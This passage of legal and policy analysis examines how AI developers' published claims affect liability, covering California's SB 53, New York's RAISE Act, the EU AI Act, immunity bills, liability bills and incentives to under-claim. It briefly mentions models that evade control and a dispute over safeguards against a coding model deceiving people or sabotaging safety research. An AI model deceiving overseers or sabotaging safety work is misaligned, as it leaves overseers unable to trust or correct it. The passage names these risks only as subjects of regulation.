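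The distinction between evidence and offence also affects the rule for claim-based liability set out at the beginning, under which a court treats a harm as foreseeable if the developer's statement describes it. This goes further than letting a jury weigh the statement, and a developer could argue that the law was penalising an honest warning. That argument is not overwhelming, because the injured person would still have to prove that the developer was careless. But the rule would be safer if the statement created only a presumption of foreseeability, which the developer could rebut by showing, for example, that it had copied a standard warning or was speaking about the industry in general.

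## Laws and bills that require claims or reward them with immunity

Lawyers suing OpenAI have to rely on what the company chose to publish, but legislators can decide what developers must publish and what legal effect it has. California already requires large developers to describe their models' intended uses and risks, and can fine them for misleading the public. Two bills would protect developers from some lawsuits if they published such descriptions. Other proposals would make it easier to sue developers, partly on the basis of their own claims and records.

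| Measure | Main effect on developers | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | Must publish intended uses and risk assessments; fines for misleading statements | In force since January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Similar duties | Signed in December 2025; applies from January 2027 |
| AI Act (EU) | Declared purpose decides which duties apply | Duties for general-purpose models in force; most high-risk duties still to come |
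| RISE Act (US Senate) | Immunity for errors in professional work, in return for publication | Bill, introduced June 2025 |
| SB 3444 (Illinois) | Immunity for catastrophic harm, in return for publication | Bill, back in the Senate's Assignments Committee since May 2026 |
| AI LEAD Act (US Senate) | Liability for defects, missing warnings and broken express warranties | Bill, introduced September 2025 |
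| CLAIM Act (US House) | Easier lawsuits by people whom AI agents harm | Discussion draft, October 2026 |
| Frontier AI Product Liability Act | Documentation and testing help decide whether a model is defective | Model bill for states to copy, July 2026 |

### California's duty to publish

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Such a developer must:

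1. publish a framework that explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it does about them, and then comply with that framework;
2. publish a report with each new or substantially modified model, giving its intended uses, any general restrictions on use, and summaries of the risk assessments and their results; and
3. make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk, or about whether it is following its framework.

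A system card can serve as the report. Smaller developers of such models have to publish only the basic facts, including the intended uses and restrictions.

SB 53 therefore requires developers to make two kinds of claim that used to be voluntary, the declared use and the limiting statement, but it doesn't require them to be precise. A developer could probably comply by writing that its model is for "general assistance", and it need not publish an error rate for any ordinary task. The ban on false statements is also narrow because it concerns catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful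 human oversight, or a model that evades control. The developer of the clinic's customer-service agent could invent the agent's 2 per cent error rate without breaking this ban, though doing so might break ordinary consumer law.

For larger disasters, the word "foreseeable" in that definition could help plaintiffs. A developer whose report concludes that its model poses a catastrophic risk has described a risk that is foreseeable by the statute's definition, and would have difficulty arguing in court later that it was unforeseeable.

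The law excuses a false statement only if it was both made in good faith and reasonable under the circumstances. An honest but careless claim can therefore lead to a penalty, whereas investors who sue for fraud must prove intent or recklessness. The safe harbour for company forecasts gives speakers even more protection.

Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty, which depends on the severity of the violation and cannot exceed $1 million. That maximum is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company that makes $500 million a year. It is 400 times the $2,500 per violation that Attorney General Rob Bonta wants from OpenAI under the Unfair Competition Law, although courts may count far more violations under that law. The penalty applies only to large developers, so a smaller one that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the law but owes no penalty under it.

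SB 53 gives an injured person no direct remedy, but it leaves existing rights and remedies intact, so a plaintiff can still use a developer's published report as evidence in a negligence case. A developer that redacts part of a report must keep the full version for five years, so the redacted text should still exist when a lawsuit reaches discovery.

A plaintiff might also argue that violating SB 53 was itself negligent. California courts presume negligence when someone violates a statute and the violation causes the kind of injury the statute was meant to prevent, to a person it was meant to protect. This would be hard to show for a misleading sentence in a report, which rarely causes the injury. It would be easier if the developer had left out a safeguard that its framework promised and that would have stopped an attack.

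### The case for and against SB 53

Supporters see the law as a way to learn about AI risk before regulating it in more detail, because publication produces evidence. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on putting SB 53 into practice, warns that acting too early may lock in rules that don't work, while waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm.

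Anthropic supported the bill, and the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) reprints the company's argument. Anthropic wrote that the leading developers already published frameworks and system cards, but that competition might tempt them to publish less. It argued that a legal duty to disclose would stop a developer from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. The committee's analysis also cites the tobacco companies, which hid what they knew about smoking and cancer.

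Business groups, including the California Chamber of Commerce, objected that a company could be fined $1 million for a paperwork error without a chance to correct it first. They also complained that the bill left out small developers of powerful models, such as China's DeepSeek, and didn't make clear that a developer isn't responsible for a model that an unrelated company has substantially modified.

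Other critics think the law is too weak. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) says legislators weakened it after lobbying by the technology industry. The committee's list of late changes supports that description. Legislators removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and added the good-faith exception. They also made confidential the assessments of models that developers use only internally. That last change looks worse since the Hugging Face attack, which involved unreleased OpenAI models.

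The $1 million penalty is a maximum, and the amount must reflect the severity of the violation, which weakens the objection about paperwork. A short period to correct minor omissions would still do the public little harm. That period should not cover false statements, because a developer could then mislead the public until somebody noticed.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first public accusation under SB 53 came about five weeks after the law took effect. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in early February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model the company rated "high" for cybersecurity risk under its own framework. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said the framework therefore required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging safety research, and that OpenAI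 appeared to have released the model without them.

OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the safeguards were necessary only if a model combined high cyber risk with "long-range autonomy", the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed this model lacked that ability. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the model's system card. Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that sponsored SB 53, said the wording did not look ambiguous to him. OpenAI also admitted that it had no definitive test for long-range autonomy and relied on indirect measures. The Midas Project pointed out that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

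If the case went to court, much would depend on which part of SB 53 the attorney general used. The good-faith exception covers misleading statements but not a failure to comply with the framework, so OpenAI's sincere belief in its own reading would not automatically excuse such a failure. A judge would have to decide what the framework meant, and SB 53 contains no rule for resolving ambiguity. Courts often read an unclear contract against the party that wrote it. It would be fair to read a framework the same way, since the developer writes it and can revise it at any time, provided it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

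That freedom to revise is also the law's main weakness, because a developer can lawfully replace a promise it finds inconvenient with a weaker one. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, summarised the duty as adopting a safety plan of the company's choice, being honest about it and changing it when necessary.

The California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny an investigation, and no public enforcement action appears to have followed. The office said in *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) that it was monitoring the AI industry's compliance with California laws more broadly.

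### New York, Illinois and Congress

New York's RAISE Act also requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The bill that reached Governor Kathy Hochul allowed penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. She signed it in December 2025 after legislators agreed to reduce these to $1 million and $3 million and to bring the text closer to California's SB 53. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, while California gives them 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. Singer and colleagues note that SB 53 has inspired a similar framework in Illinois.

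Congress might replace all of these. In June 2026, Representatives Lori Trahan (Democrat) and Jay Obernolte (Republican) released a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would require large developers to publish and follow plans for catastrophic risks and undergo outside audits, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2026). In return, it would override state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes a safety group's complaint that the plan does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

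*Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators have drafted a stronger version, which would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models and override state AI laws. A federal duty of care could settle the first element of negligence, which Abungu considers most in need of reform, but only if injured people could rely on it in court. A broad override could also remove claims they now have under state law.

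### Intended purpose in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives a developer's declared use more legal effect than SB 53 does. It defines *intended purpose* as the use the provider intends, as shown by its instructions, sales material, other statements and technical documentation. Some purposes, such as screening job applicants, make a system "high-risk", which means the provider must test it, state its accuracy in the instructions and manage its risks.

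Those risks include *reasonably foreseeable misuse*, which the act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. The maker of a high-risk system therefore can't ignore a dangerous use just because its instructions forbid it. But a developer whose declared purpose keeps its product out of the high-risk category has no such duty under the act, however predictable the misuse. A limiting statement thus has the greatest effect when the law classifies the product.

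In the clinic example, the developer declared the agent's purpose as customer service, which is not high-risk. Software that advises patients on doses would normally be a medical device that needs outside assessment, and the AI Act treats most such devices as high-risk. If the clinic changed the agent's purpose to advising on doses, it would take over the provider's duties. The developer would ordinarily have to give the clinic the necessary information and technical help, unless it had clearly ruled out turning the agent into a high-risk system. "Not for medical advice" might be clear enough. The clinic would then have to document a model that it had not built and could not inspect.

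Separate rules require providers of general-purpose models to document the tasks each model is meant to perform and its acceptable use policy, and to give that documentation to regulators on request. Providers must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits. Most of this information is not public, unlike a report under SB 53.

These rules have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. The European Commission gained the power to fine providers in August 2026. It can fine them up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, including for misleading answers to its requests for information. Most duties for high-risk systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated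 products such as medical devices.

The AI Act gives victims no right to compensation. They would have to sue under the Product Liability Directive, where a breach of the AI Act's duties could trigger the presumption that the product was defective.

### Immunity for errors in professional work

Some legislators would reward publication instead of requiring it. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls immunity a "carrot" that, in principle, encourages companies to be fully open. The argument has some merit, because a developer that publishes an awkward test result gives plaintiffs evidence. If publishing the result also protected the developer, its lawyers would have less reason to suppress it.

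Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the U.S. Congress' *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025* (2025), or RISE Act, on 12 June 2025. (New York's similarly named RAISE Act gives no immunity.) It concerns AI tools used by "learned professionals", such as doctors and lawyers, who hold a licence and exercise independent judgment. A developer would be immune from civil liability for the tool's errors if, before deployment, it had:

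- published a model card covering the tool's training data, test results, intended uses and limitations;
- published the model specification, which includes the hidden instructions that shape the tool's behaviour; and
- given professionals clear documentation of known limitations, ways the tool fails and the areas where its use is appropriate.

The developer could withhold only trade secrets unrelated to safety, and would have to justify each omission in writing. It would lose its immunity if it acted recklessly or engaged in wilful misconduct. Clients could still sue for fraud or knowing misrepresentation.

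According to the bill's findings, professionals already have a duty to understand their tools but cannot do so if developers keep the tools' limits secret, and uncertainty about who pays for errors discourages useful adoption. On this reasoning, a doctor with proper documentation can decide when to trust the tool and take responsibility for that decision.

This is a reasonable division of labour when the doctor can spot the error, but it works less well when the doctor can't. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against extreme risks from AI, argues that developers have nearly exclusive access to the information needed to determine whether a model is safe, while the businesses that use it have little ability to test it. A doctor might learn from a model card that a tool gets 2 per cent of doses wrong and still be unable to recognise which ones.

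The RISE Act's definition of "error" includes a tool's failure to do something it "expressly or implicitly represents itself as capable of performing", so, oddly, the immunity would extend to false capability claims. Suppose a developer honestly but wrongly told doctors that its tool never confuses two similar drugs. Honesty would be no defence under *Baxter v. Ford*, but the RISE Act would make the developer immune unless it was reckless, and an injured patient would probably have to sue the doctor.

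The definition also covers a false or incomplete answer that "a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm". For bad answers, the immunity therefore protects the developer in the cases where a court hearing a negligence claim would find the harm foreseeable. The immunity might not cover a wrong answer whose harm nobody could have foreseen, but a negligence claim over that answer would usually fail anyway.

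The duty to update is the best part of the bill. A developer must revise its documents within 30 days of deploying a new version or discovering a new and material way the tool fails. If it discovers on 1 March that the tool confuses two drugs, it has until 31 March. It would normally remain immune if a patient took the wrong drug on 20 March, but it would lose immunity for an injury on 10 April if it still had not updated the documents and the omission caused the injury. Thirty days is a long time for a drug error, and a better rule would require an urgent warning when the failure could kill someone.

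The RISE Act would probably not protect the developer in the clinic example, because the agent answered the patient without any professional judging the answer. If a doctor had asked the agent about the dose and passed on its reply, the immunity might apply. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, but Congress did not enact it by its proposed starting date of 1 December 2025. It will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends in early January 2027.

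### Immunity for catastrophes

Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), offers protection for much larger disasters. It covers any "critical harm", meaning the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or at least $1 billion in property damage. A frontier model must have caused or materially enabled the harm, either through a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon or by acting, without meaningful human intervention, in a way that would be a crime if a human did it.

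A developer would not be liable if it did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly, published a safety protocol and a transparency report, and followed the protocol before releasing the model. Victims would therefore lose their claims for ordinary negligence. If a careless developer met these conditions, the people its model injured could sue for negligence if there were 99 of them, but not if there were 100.

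The words "prior to the release" also weaken the condition. The protocol must describe how the developer will monitor a model it runs and respond to critical harm. But the immunity depends only on what the developer did before release, so a developer could stop monitoring the day after release and keep its immunity unless a court found it reckless.

Another clause exempts a developer even from the duties to publish a protocol, follow it and publish a report if the developer "does not reasonably foresee any material difference" in capabilities or risks between the new model and one it previously evaluated in a similar way. Legislators presumably wanted to spare developers from repeating the paperwork for every minor update, which is sensible, but the clause lets a developer rely on an unpublished prediction instead of a public claim. In negligence law, a plaintiff uses foreseeability to show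 that the developer should have taken care, whereas here the developer would use its failure to foresee a change to avoid the conditions of its immunity.

Suppose a model completed 2 per cent of a set of hacking exercises. Its developer predicts the same result for the successor and publishes nothing, but the successor completes 6 per cent, and criminals use it to shut down a hospital network. The hint-based forecasting method described earlier had a median error of about four percentage points, so the developer could argue that its prediction was reasonable. Victims would have no published forecast to compare with the result, so they would need discovery to find out whether the developer had made a serious prediction.

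The clause has limits. The word "reasonably" lets a court reject a prediction that no competent developer would have made. The developer must also compare the new model with one it actually evaluated, so it cannot chain together a series of small, untested changes. A developer that advertised its new model as a major advance would struggle to claim that it foresaw no material difference. Legislators could fix most of the problem by requiring the developer to publish the prediction, its basis and the tests behind it at release. The prediction would then be an ex ante capability claim that a court could check.

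A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by agreeing to the EU's requirements for general-purpose models or by letting a federal agency evaluate its models. The federal route is stronger in one respect, because someone outside the company would examine the models.

OpenAI supported SB 3444 in April 2026, arguing that it addressed the most serious risks and would help avoid a patchwork of state rules. Anthropic opposed the bill because it wanted transparency laws to keep companies accountable. OpenAI later disavowed the bill. According to the Illinois General Assembly's *AI Model Safety* (2026), the bill missed its committee deadline and went back to the Assignments Committee on 22 May. It will expire in January 2027 if the legislature takes no further action.

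Immunity is easier to defend when it covers professionals' use of AI, as in the RISE Act, than when it covers catastrophes, as in SB 3444. A patient may have a claim against the doctor, whereas the victims of a cyberattack could sue only the attackers, who may never be found. The public also needs developers to take the most care where the possible loss is largest.

### Proposals that would help people sue

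The Trump administration prefers lawsuits to new AI rules. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and former White House AI adviser David Sacks think existing liability law would work better than new regulation. Legal experts told Eastland that existing law may be too weak, and that few precedents show who pays when an AI agent causes harm. Several proposals would change the law to specify who pays.

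Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would create a federal product liability claim against AI developers for defective design, failure to warn, breach of express warranty and unreasonably dangerous defects. Injured people could sue, and so could federal and state attorneys general, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *One Pager AI LEAD Act*. The sponsors argue that companies will make safety a priority only if they have to pay for the harm they cause.

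The express warranty claim would enforce developers' statements most directly. Under current law, the clinic would first have to persuade a court that a hosted AI service counts as "goods", and the bill would remove that obstacle. The patient would benefit less if courts still required the statement to have been part of a bargain. According to the committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act*, the bill would also cover lawsuits begun after its enactment over earlier harm, so a developer could face a federal claim over an advertisement it wrote years earlier. This would be less unfair to the developer if the advertisement made a factual claim that was already false when it appeared.

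Like the RISE Act, this bill will lapse in January unless Congress passes it. Two arguments against broader liability are weaker against a claim for breach of warranty, because a developer can avoid that liability by promising only what its product can do. The first is the RISE Act's finding that legal uncertainty already holds back useful tools, and the second is Ramakrishnan's argument that developers capture only part of the benefit their models create.

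Trahan's CLAIM Act (Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct Act) is at an earlier stage. She released it as a discussion draft on 7 October 2026, according to Targeted News Service. Wu (2026), in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*, reports that it would clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their agents and make it easier for third parties to sue. That would matter most to people like the clinic's patient, who have no contract with the developer and never read its claims.

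The Future of Life Institute's model bill, Tsalidis's *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*, would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A developer could not defend itself by arguing that the model acted autonomously or unexpectedly. The plaintiff would still have to prove a defect, and the court would consider how well the developer had tested the model, controlled it and documented its "known limitations, residual risks, and intended operational envelope".

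If the model behind the clinic's agent met the bill's definition, the case would go roughly as follows:

1. **Who is the manufacturer?** The developer could escape only by proving that someone else had substantially altered the model, in a way it could not reasonably have foreseen, and that this caused the harm. Letting the agent answer a new kind of question would probably not count as an alteration. If it did, logs full of questions about pills would show that the developer should have foreseen it.
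2. **Was the model defective?** The developer would cite "not for medical advice" as documentation of the model's limits. The patient would reply that the bill also asks about testing in any high-risk field where people will foreseeably use the model, and that the developer had published tests only on orders, bills and deliveries.
3. **What happens to private test results?** The developer would have to keep its test records for at least six years after release. If it had measured a 12 per cent error rate on medication questions and could not produce the record, the court could draw an inference against it.
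4. **Who pays?** The patient could collect the full $40,000 from the developer, compared with $13,200 under the division of fault in the earlier example. The developer could then recover the clinic's share, but a contract that made the clinic pay the developer's share too would be void.

The rule on records is the most useful part for claim-based liability, because it covers what the developer knew as well as what it announced. The bill's payment rule is harsher, since a developer that had clearly excluded medical use might have to pay all the damages if the clinic that ignored the exclusion went bankrupt. Supporters can answer that otherwise the patient, who had even less control over the agent, would bear the loss.

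## Why developers might claim too little, and what could counter it

If courts use developers' claims to establish what they foresaw, developers will adjust what they claim. *Under-claiming* means stating a narrower use or a lower capability than the developer expects, to reduce liability. Whether this benefits the developer depends mostly on how much protection the law gives in return.

### When a narrow claim pays

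Suppose a developer can market the same model either for every kind of question or for every kind except medical ones. It would earn $100 million with the broad claim and $90 million with the narrow one, because a few customers would take the exclusion seriously and go elsewhere. Everyone else would ask medical questions anyway, and the resulting injuries would have an expected cost of $20 million under either claim.

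| What the law does | Broad claim | Narrow claim |
|---|---|---|
| The exclusion removes liability | 100 − 20 = **80** | **90** |
| Foreseeable use still counts | 100 − 20 = **80** | 90 − 20 = **70** |

If excluding a use removes liability for it, the developer gives up 10 in sales to escape 20 in damages. Patients are no safer, and they bear the cost of their own injuries. If the developer remains liable for foreseeable use despite the exclusion, excluding the use only loses customers, so the developer makes the broad claim.

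Developers therefore have the most reason to under-claim when injuries are expensive and customers ignore exclusions. If excluding medical questions costs a chatbot company only 1 in sales, it would gain from the exclusion even if it otherwise expected to pay only 2 in damages. Developers have less reason to under-claim when victims seldom sue. If victims recovered a quarter of their losses on average, the broad claim would bring in 95, and the developer would have no reason to exclude anything.

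The example assumes that the exclusion changes nobody's behaviour, which is too pessimistic if the developer enforces it. Suppose the developer spends 3 on training the model to refer medication questions to a pharmacist, and this reduces the expected harm from 20 to 5. If the developer is liable for foreseeable use, the narrow claim now yields 90 − 3 − 5 = 82, compared with 80 for the broad claim. If stating the exclusion is enough to remove liability, the developer gets 90 by stating it and 87 by also enforcing it, which gives the developer a financial reason not to enforce it.

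These sums leave out the people a correct medical answer would have helped. A narrow claim that prevents some injuries may still be bad for society if the model was usually right and its users had no doctor to ask.

### Exclusions, vague wording and mixed messages

Some developers exclude an entire subject, as chatbot companies do with health. A company can also list so many exceptions that nobody could use the product without meeting one. Axios' *Tesla says "Full Self-Driving" software doesn't actually make cars autonomous* (2021) quotes a November 2020 letter from Tesla to California's Department of Motor Vehicles, which regulates the testing of self-driving cars. Tesla wrote that a trial version of its Full Self-Driving software could not recognise or respond to road debris, emergency vehicles, construction zones, bad weather or unmapped roads, among other things. The list may well have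 been accurate, but drivers can't plan trips to avoid emergency vehicles, so a list like this does little to guide use and mainly helps the company argue later that it gave notice.

Vague wording makes a claim hard to disprove. The Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s response to the DMV’s false-advertising allegations* (2023) notes that Elon Musk usually hedged his wilder predictions about self-driving with words like "expect" and "hope". Tesla's marketing was bolder, promising trips "with no action required by the person in the driver's seat", but even that sentence stated only an aim, describing what the system was "designed to be able" to do. The DMV still cited it as false. An AI developer can hedge similarly by writing that its model is "intended to support" a task, without committing to how often the model gets the task right.

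A company can also make different claims to different audiences. In January 2021 Musk told investors he was "highly confident" that a Tesla would drive itself more reliably than a human that year, according to The Verge Today. In March California's DMV asked CJ Moore, a director of Autopilot software, about Musk's claims. *Tesla engineer told California DMV that Elon Musk overstated self-driving capability* (Los Angeles Times, 2021) describes an official's memo of the conversation, which records that what Musk had said "does not match engineering reality". Tesla was selling the software to customers as Full Self-Driving, but it had assured the DMV in writing that even the finished version would only assist a human driver.

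A company can honestly tell investors what it hopes to build and a regulator what it has built so far, but that doesn't explain this case, since Tesla's own engineer disagreed with the forecast. In December 2025 the California DMV adopted a judge's conclusion that Tesla's use of "autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability" in its marketing broke state law (*DMV Finds Tesla Violated California State Law*, 2025). The DMV gave Tesla a chance to correct the problem before any penalty. The decision came more than three years after the DMV filed its complaint, and an AI developer could replace its models several times in that period.

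### "Research use only"

Developers can use a research label to warn people that a product is unfinished and that they shouldn't rely on it. The label can also exempt the product from regulations. In the United States, most of the rules for diagnostic tests don't apply to a laboratory test that is still in development if its maker labels it "For Research Use Only" and does not present it as an effective diagnostic.

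Sellers of other products have copied the phrase. In December 2024 the FDA sent warning letters to several websites that sold semaglutide and similar weight-loss drugs under research labels. The sites also described how the drugs helped people lose weight, so the agency treated them as sellers of unapproved medicines despite the labels.

AI developers use research labels too, often sincerely. In February 2023 Meta offered its first LLaMA language model to approved researchers under a licence that ruled out commercial use. About a week later someone posted its weights on the forum 4chan. Meta's vetting of applicants did more than a label alone would have, but anyone who received the file could copy it. A leak was reasonably foreseeable, and a developer in that position should consider before release what strangers could do with the model.

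The EU's AI Act exempts models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. The word "solely" should keep the exemption narrow. If a company charges businesses a monthly fee for a "research preview" and advertises the work it can do for them, a court has good reason to disregard the word "research".

### Driving-automation levels

Car makers have years of experience with legal categories that depend on a maker's stated intent. Standard J3016, from the engineering association SAE International, sorts driving automation into six levels, from 0 to 5. At Level 2 the car steers and controls its speed while a human supervises constantly. At Level 3 the car does all the driving in certain conditions, and the human must take over when it asks. A Level 4 car can also bring itself to a safe stop without human help, and a Level 5 car can drive wherever a person could.

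The maker assigns a feature's level based on how it intends the finished feature to work, not on any test. Federal policy in 2016 left this decision with manufacturers, although the road safety agency would review their choices and tell them if it disagreed, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *U.S. DoT Chooses SAE J3016 for Vehicle-Autonomy Policy Guidance*.

California supervises road tests of cars at automation Level 3 and above. Tesla classified Full Self-Driving as Level 2 and let selected customers try the unfinished software on public roads. Widen and Koopman, in *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation, Does Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta Release Comply with Law?*, argue that this classification let the company avoid supervision. They think the software's real abilities put it at Level 3 or 4, in which case testing it with ordinary customers was unlawful.

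Under J3016, a feature's level depends on the design of the finished feature, so a prototype robotaxi doesn't drop to Level 2 just because someone sits behind the wheel during tests. This counts against Tesla if it argues that its feature was Level 2 because a human was supervising. The law professor Bryant Walker Smith (2021) makes a similar point about California's rules, which provide for testing autonomous vehicles with a driver. That category would be empty if the driver's presence meant the car was not autonomous.

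The dispute therefore depended on what Tesla intended, and Tesla had supplied evidence for both sides. In letters to the DMV, Tesla described its system as a permanent driver aid, while Musk was promising cars that drove themselves. An objective test of intent, like the one the FDA uses for medical devices, would have let the regulator weigh the promises against the letters.

Critics of the system would prefer not to have to prove intent. In his blog post *Regulating Automated Vehicles with Human Drivers* (2021), the engineer Philip Koopman complains that the industry promotes J3016, which is explicitly not a safety standard, as a basis for safety rules, and that it exploits a "Level 2 loophole" to put test vehicles on the road without oversight. In *Autonomous Vehicle Regulation & Trust* (2022), Widen and Koopman propose that the law distinguish test platforms from finished production vehicles.

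In *Time to Formally Define Level 2+ Vehicle Automation* (2024), Koopman proposes a simpler test. A feature that keeps a car on one road would stay at Level 2. A feature that can also turn at a junction or take a slip road would be "Level 2+", and regulators would treat it like Level 3. He argues that people are bad at watching a machine that is nearly always right, and that they pay less attention the better it drives. Anyone can see whether a car turns left by itself, so the classification would no longer depend on the maker's stated intent. Any fixed line will be slightly wrong, though. A feature that changes lanes at motorway speed would stay at Level 2, for example, and a maker might leave out a useful function to avoid the stricter rules.

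Legislators could similarly classify AI agents by what they can do. It is easier to check whether an agent can send messages, spend money or change medical records than whether its developer intends it for customer service. The approach would work less well for a plain chatbot, which affects the world only through what people do with its answers.

### Choosing not to know

Instead of claiming less than it knows, a developer could avoid learning about a danger at all, so that it has nothing to hide. Ramakrishnan argues that tort law encourages this, because a company's test records can become evidence against it. Once a company has found something worrying, it also has a reason not to look further.

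Makers of drugs, cars and chemicals are also tempted to claim too little, but regulators can order them to test or report. Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive is stronger in AI because no comparable regime exists, and that society also depends on a few AI companies to discover dangers that hardly anyone else has the expertise to study. Illinois's SB 3444 would add to the problem by letting developers that foresee no material change receive immunity without meeting its conditions.

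The strength of the incentive depends on what the developer has to pay for. Suppose testing its model on medical questions costs 1. The model is equally likely to be harmless or to cause injuries costing 40, for an average of 20. A fix that prevents all the injuries costs 10.

| The developer pays for | Lowest cost without testing | Lowest cost with testing |
|---|---|---|
| All harm the model causes | 10 (it fixes the model to be safe) | 6 |
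| Only dangers it knew about | 0 | 6 |
| Dangers it knew or should have known about | 10 | 6 |

Testing costs 6 on average because the developer always pays 1 for the test and pays 10 for the fix half the time. Testing saves money unless the law holds the developer responsible only for what it actually knew, in which case a developer that doesn't test pays nothing. Negligence law encourages testing in principle because it holds developers responsible for what a reasonable developer should have known.

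*Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell, 1992) reached a similar conclusion about strict liability. In its economic model, a party that must pay for all the harm it causes learns as much about the risk as society would want, because it bears the cost of its own ignorance. Ramakrishnan nevertheless thinks strict liability could make matters worse. The two views differ over whether victims can prove what harmed them. Suppose that without the developer's test results, victims can prove only a quarter of the time that the AI model injured them. A developer that doesn't test can then expect to pay 5 (a quarter of 20), which is less than the 6 it would spend on testing and fixing, so it saves money by not testing even under strict liability.

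Ramakrishnan gives a more worrying example, in which the need to prove causation gives a developer a reason to publish its model's weights, the riskier kind of release. A developer that runs a model on its own servers can log what customers do with it, and after a cyberattack those logs may show that the attacker used the model. If the developer publishes the weights instead, victims will find it much harder to prove which model the attacker used. Negligence law partly offsets this incentive because a jury might find the release itself careless, but strict liability has no similar offset.

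Developers publish weights for many other reasons, including research and competition. They also test far more than a selfish company concerned only with liability would, partly because they need to know whether their models work. Ramakrishnan accepts that money is not developers' only motive but sees no reason to assume they are much more altruistic than other manufacturers.

### Should developers have to publish what they find?

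Forcing companies to publish bad results can also discourage them from testing. *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks* (Polinsky and Shavell, 2010) analyses this in a model where each company can pay to find out how dangerous its product is. Buyers can't see the danger or whether the company has tested for it. A company publishes good results and withholds bad ones if disclosure is voluntary, but must publish whatever it finds if disclosure is mandatory.

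Suppose a company earns 100 if buyers know its product is safe, 30 if they know it is dangerous, and 60 if they know nobody has tested it. Suppose also that safe and dangerous products are equally common.

- **Mandatory disclosure.** A company that tests earns 100 or 30, an average of 65. That is only 5 more than it would earn by not testing.
- **Voluntary disclosure.** Buyers now suspect that a silent company may be hiding something, so silence earns only 50. A company that tests earns 100 if the news is good and 50 if it is bad, an average of 75. That is 25 more than it would earn by not testing.

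If the test costs 15, companies run it only when they are free to hide the result. Buyers then learn about more of the safe products, but nobody warns them about the dangerous ones. Polinsky and Shavell show that either rule, requiring disclosure or leaving it voluntary, can be better for society, depending on which effect is larger. They find the same under negligence. Under strict liability the choice of rule makes no difference, because buyers know they will receive compensation and so don't need the information.

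An earlier model, in Shavell's *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale* (1994), gives more support to mandatory disclosure. In it, sellers who are allowed to withhold information spend too much on acquiring it, and a duty to disclose makes society better off. The economics therefore doesn't settle whether AI developers should have to publish their results.

The 2010 model is also a poor guide to AI injuries for two reasons. First, the people at risk in the model are the buyers, who can respond to a company's silence by refusing to buy. The clinic's patient or the victim of a cyberattack can't do that. Second, its result for negligence assumes that companies take the right amount of care and so never have to pay damages, but nobody yet knows what that amount is for a frontier model.

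The most useful lesson for legislators from Polinsky and Shavell's model is that if a government could fully control what companies investigate, it should also make them publish the results, since a company that has to test anyway can't respond to a duty to publish by testing less. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments but leaves them considerable freedom over how to test. This combination could discourage the most revealing tests.

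### Why companies claim anything at all

Competition can push developers to claim more. A warranty costs the maker of a good product less than the maker of a bad one, so buyers can treat it as evidence of quality. Suppose two developers sell agents to clinics that each ask 5,000 questions a year. One agent gets 2 per cent wrong and the other 6 per cent. A promise to pay $100 for each wrong answer would cost the better developer $10,000 a year per clinic and the worse one $30,000. If clinics will pay an extra $20,000 a year for an agent with that promise, only the better developer gains by making it, so a clinic that can't test either agent can still tell which is better.

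Microsoft made roughly this kind of promise in 2023, when it agreed to defend business customers against copyright suits over the output of its Copilot assistants, if the customers had used its built-in filters. The signal is less useful for harm to outsiders, because the clinic is paying for its own protection and not the patient's. It also depends on the developer knowing its error rate in use.

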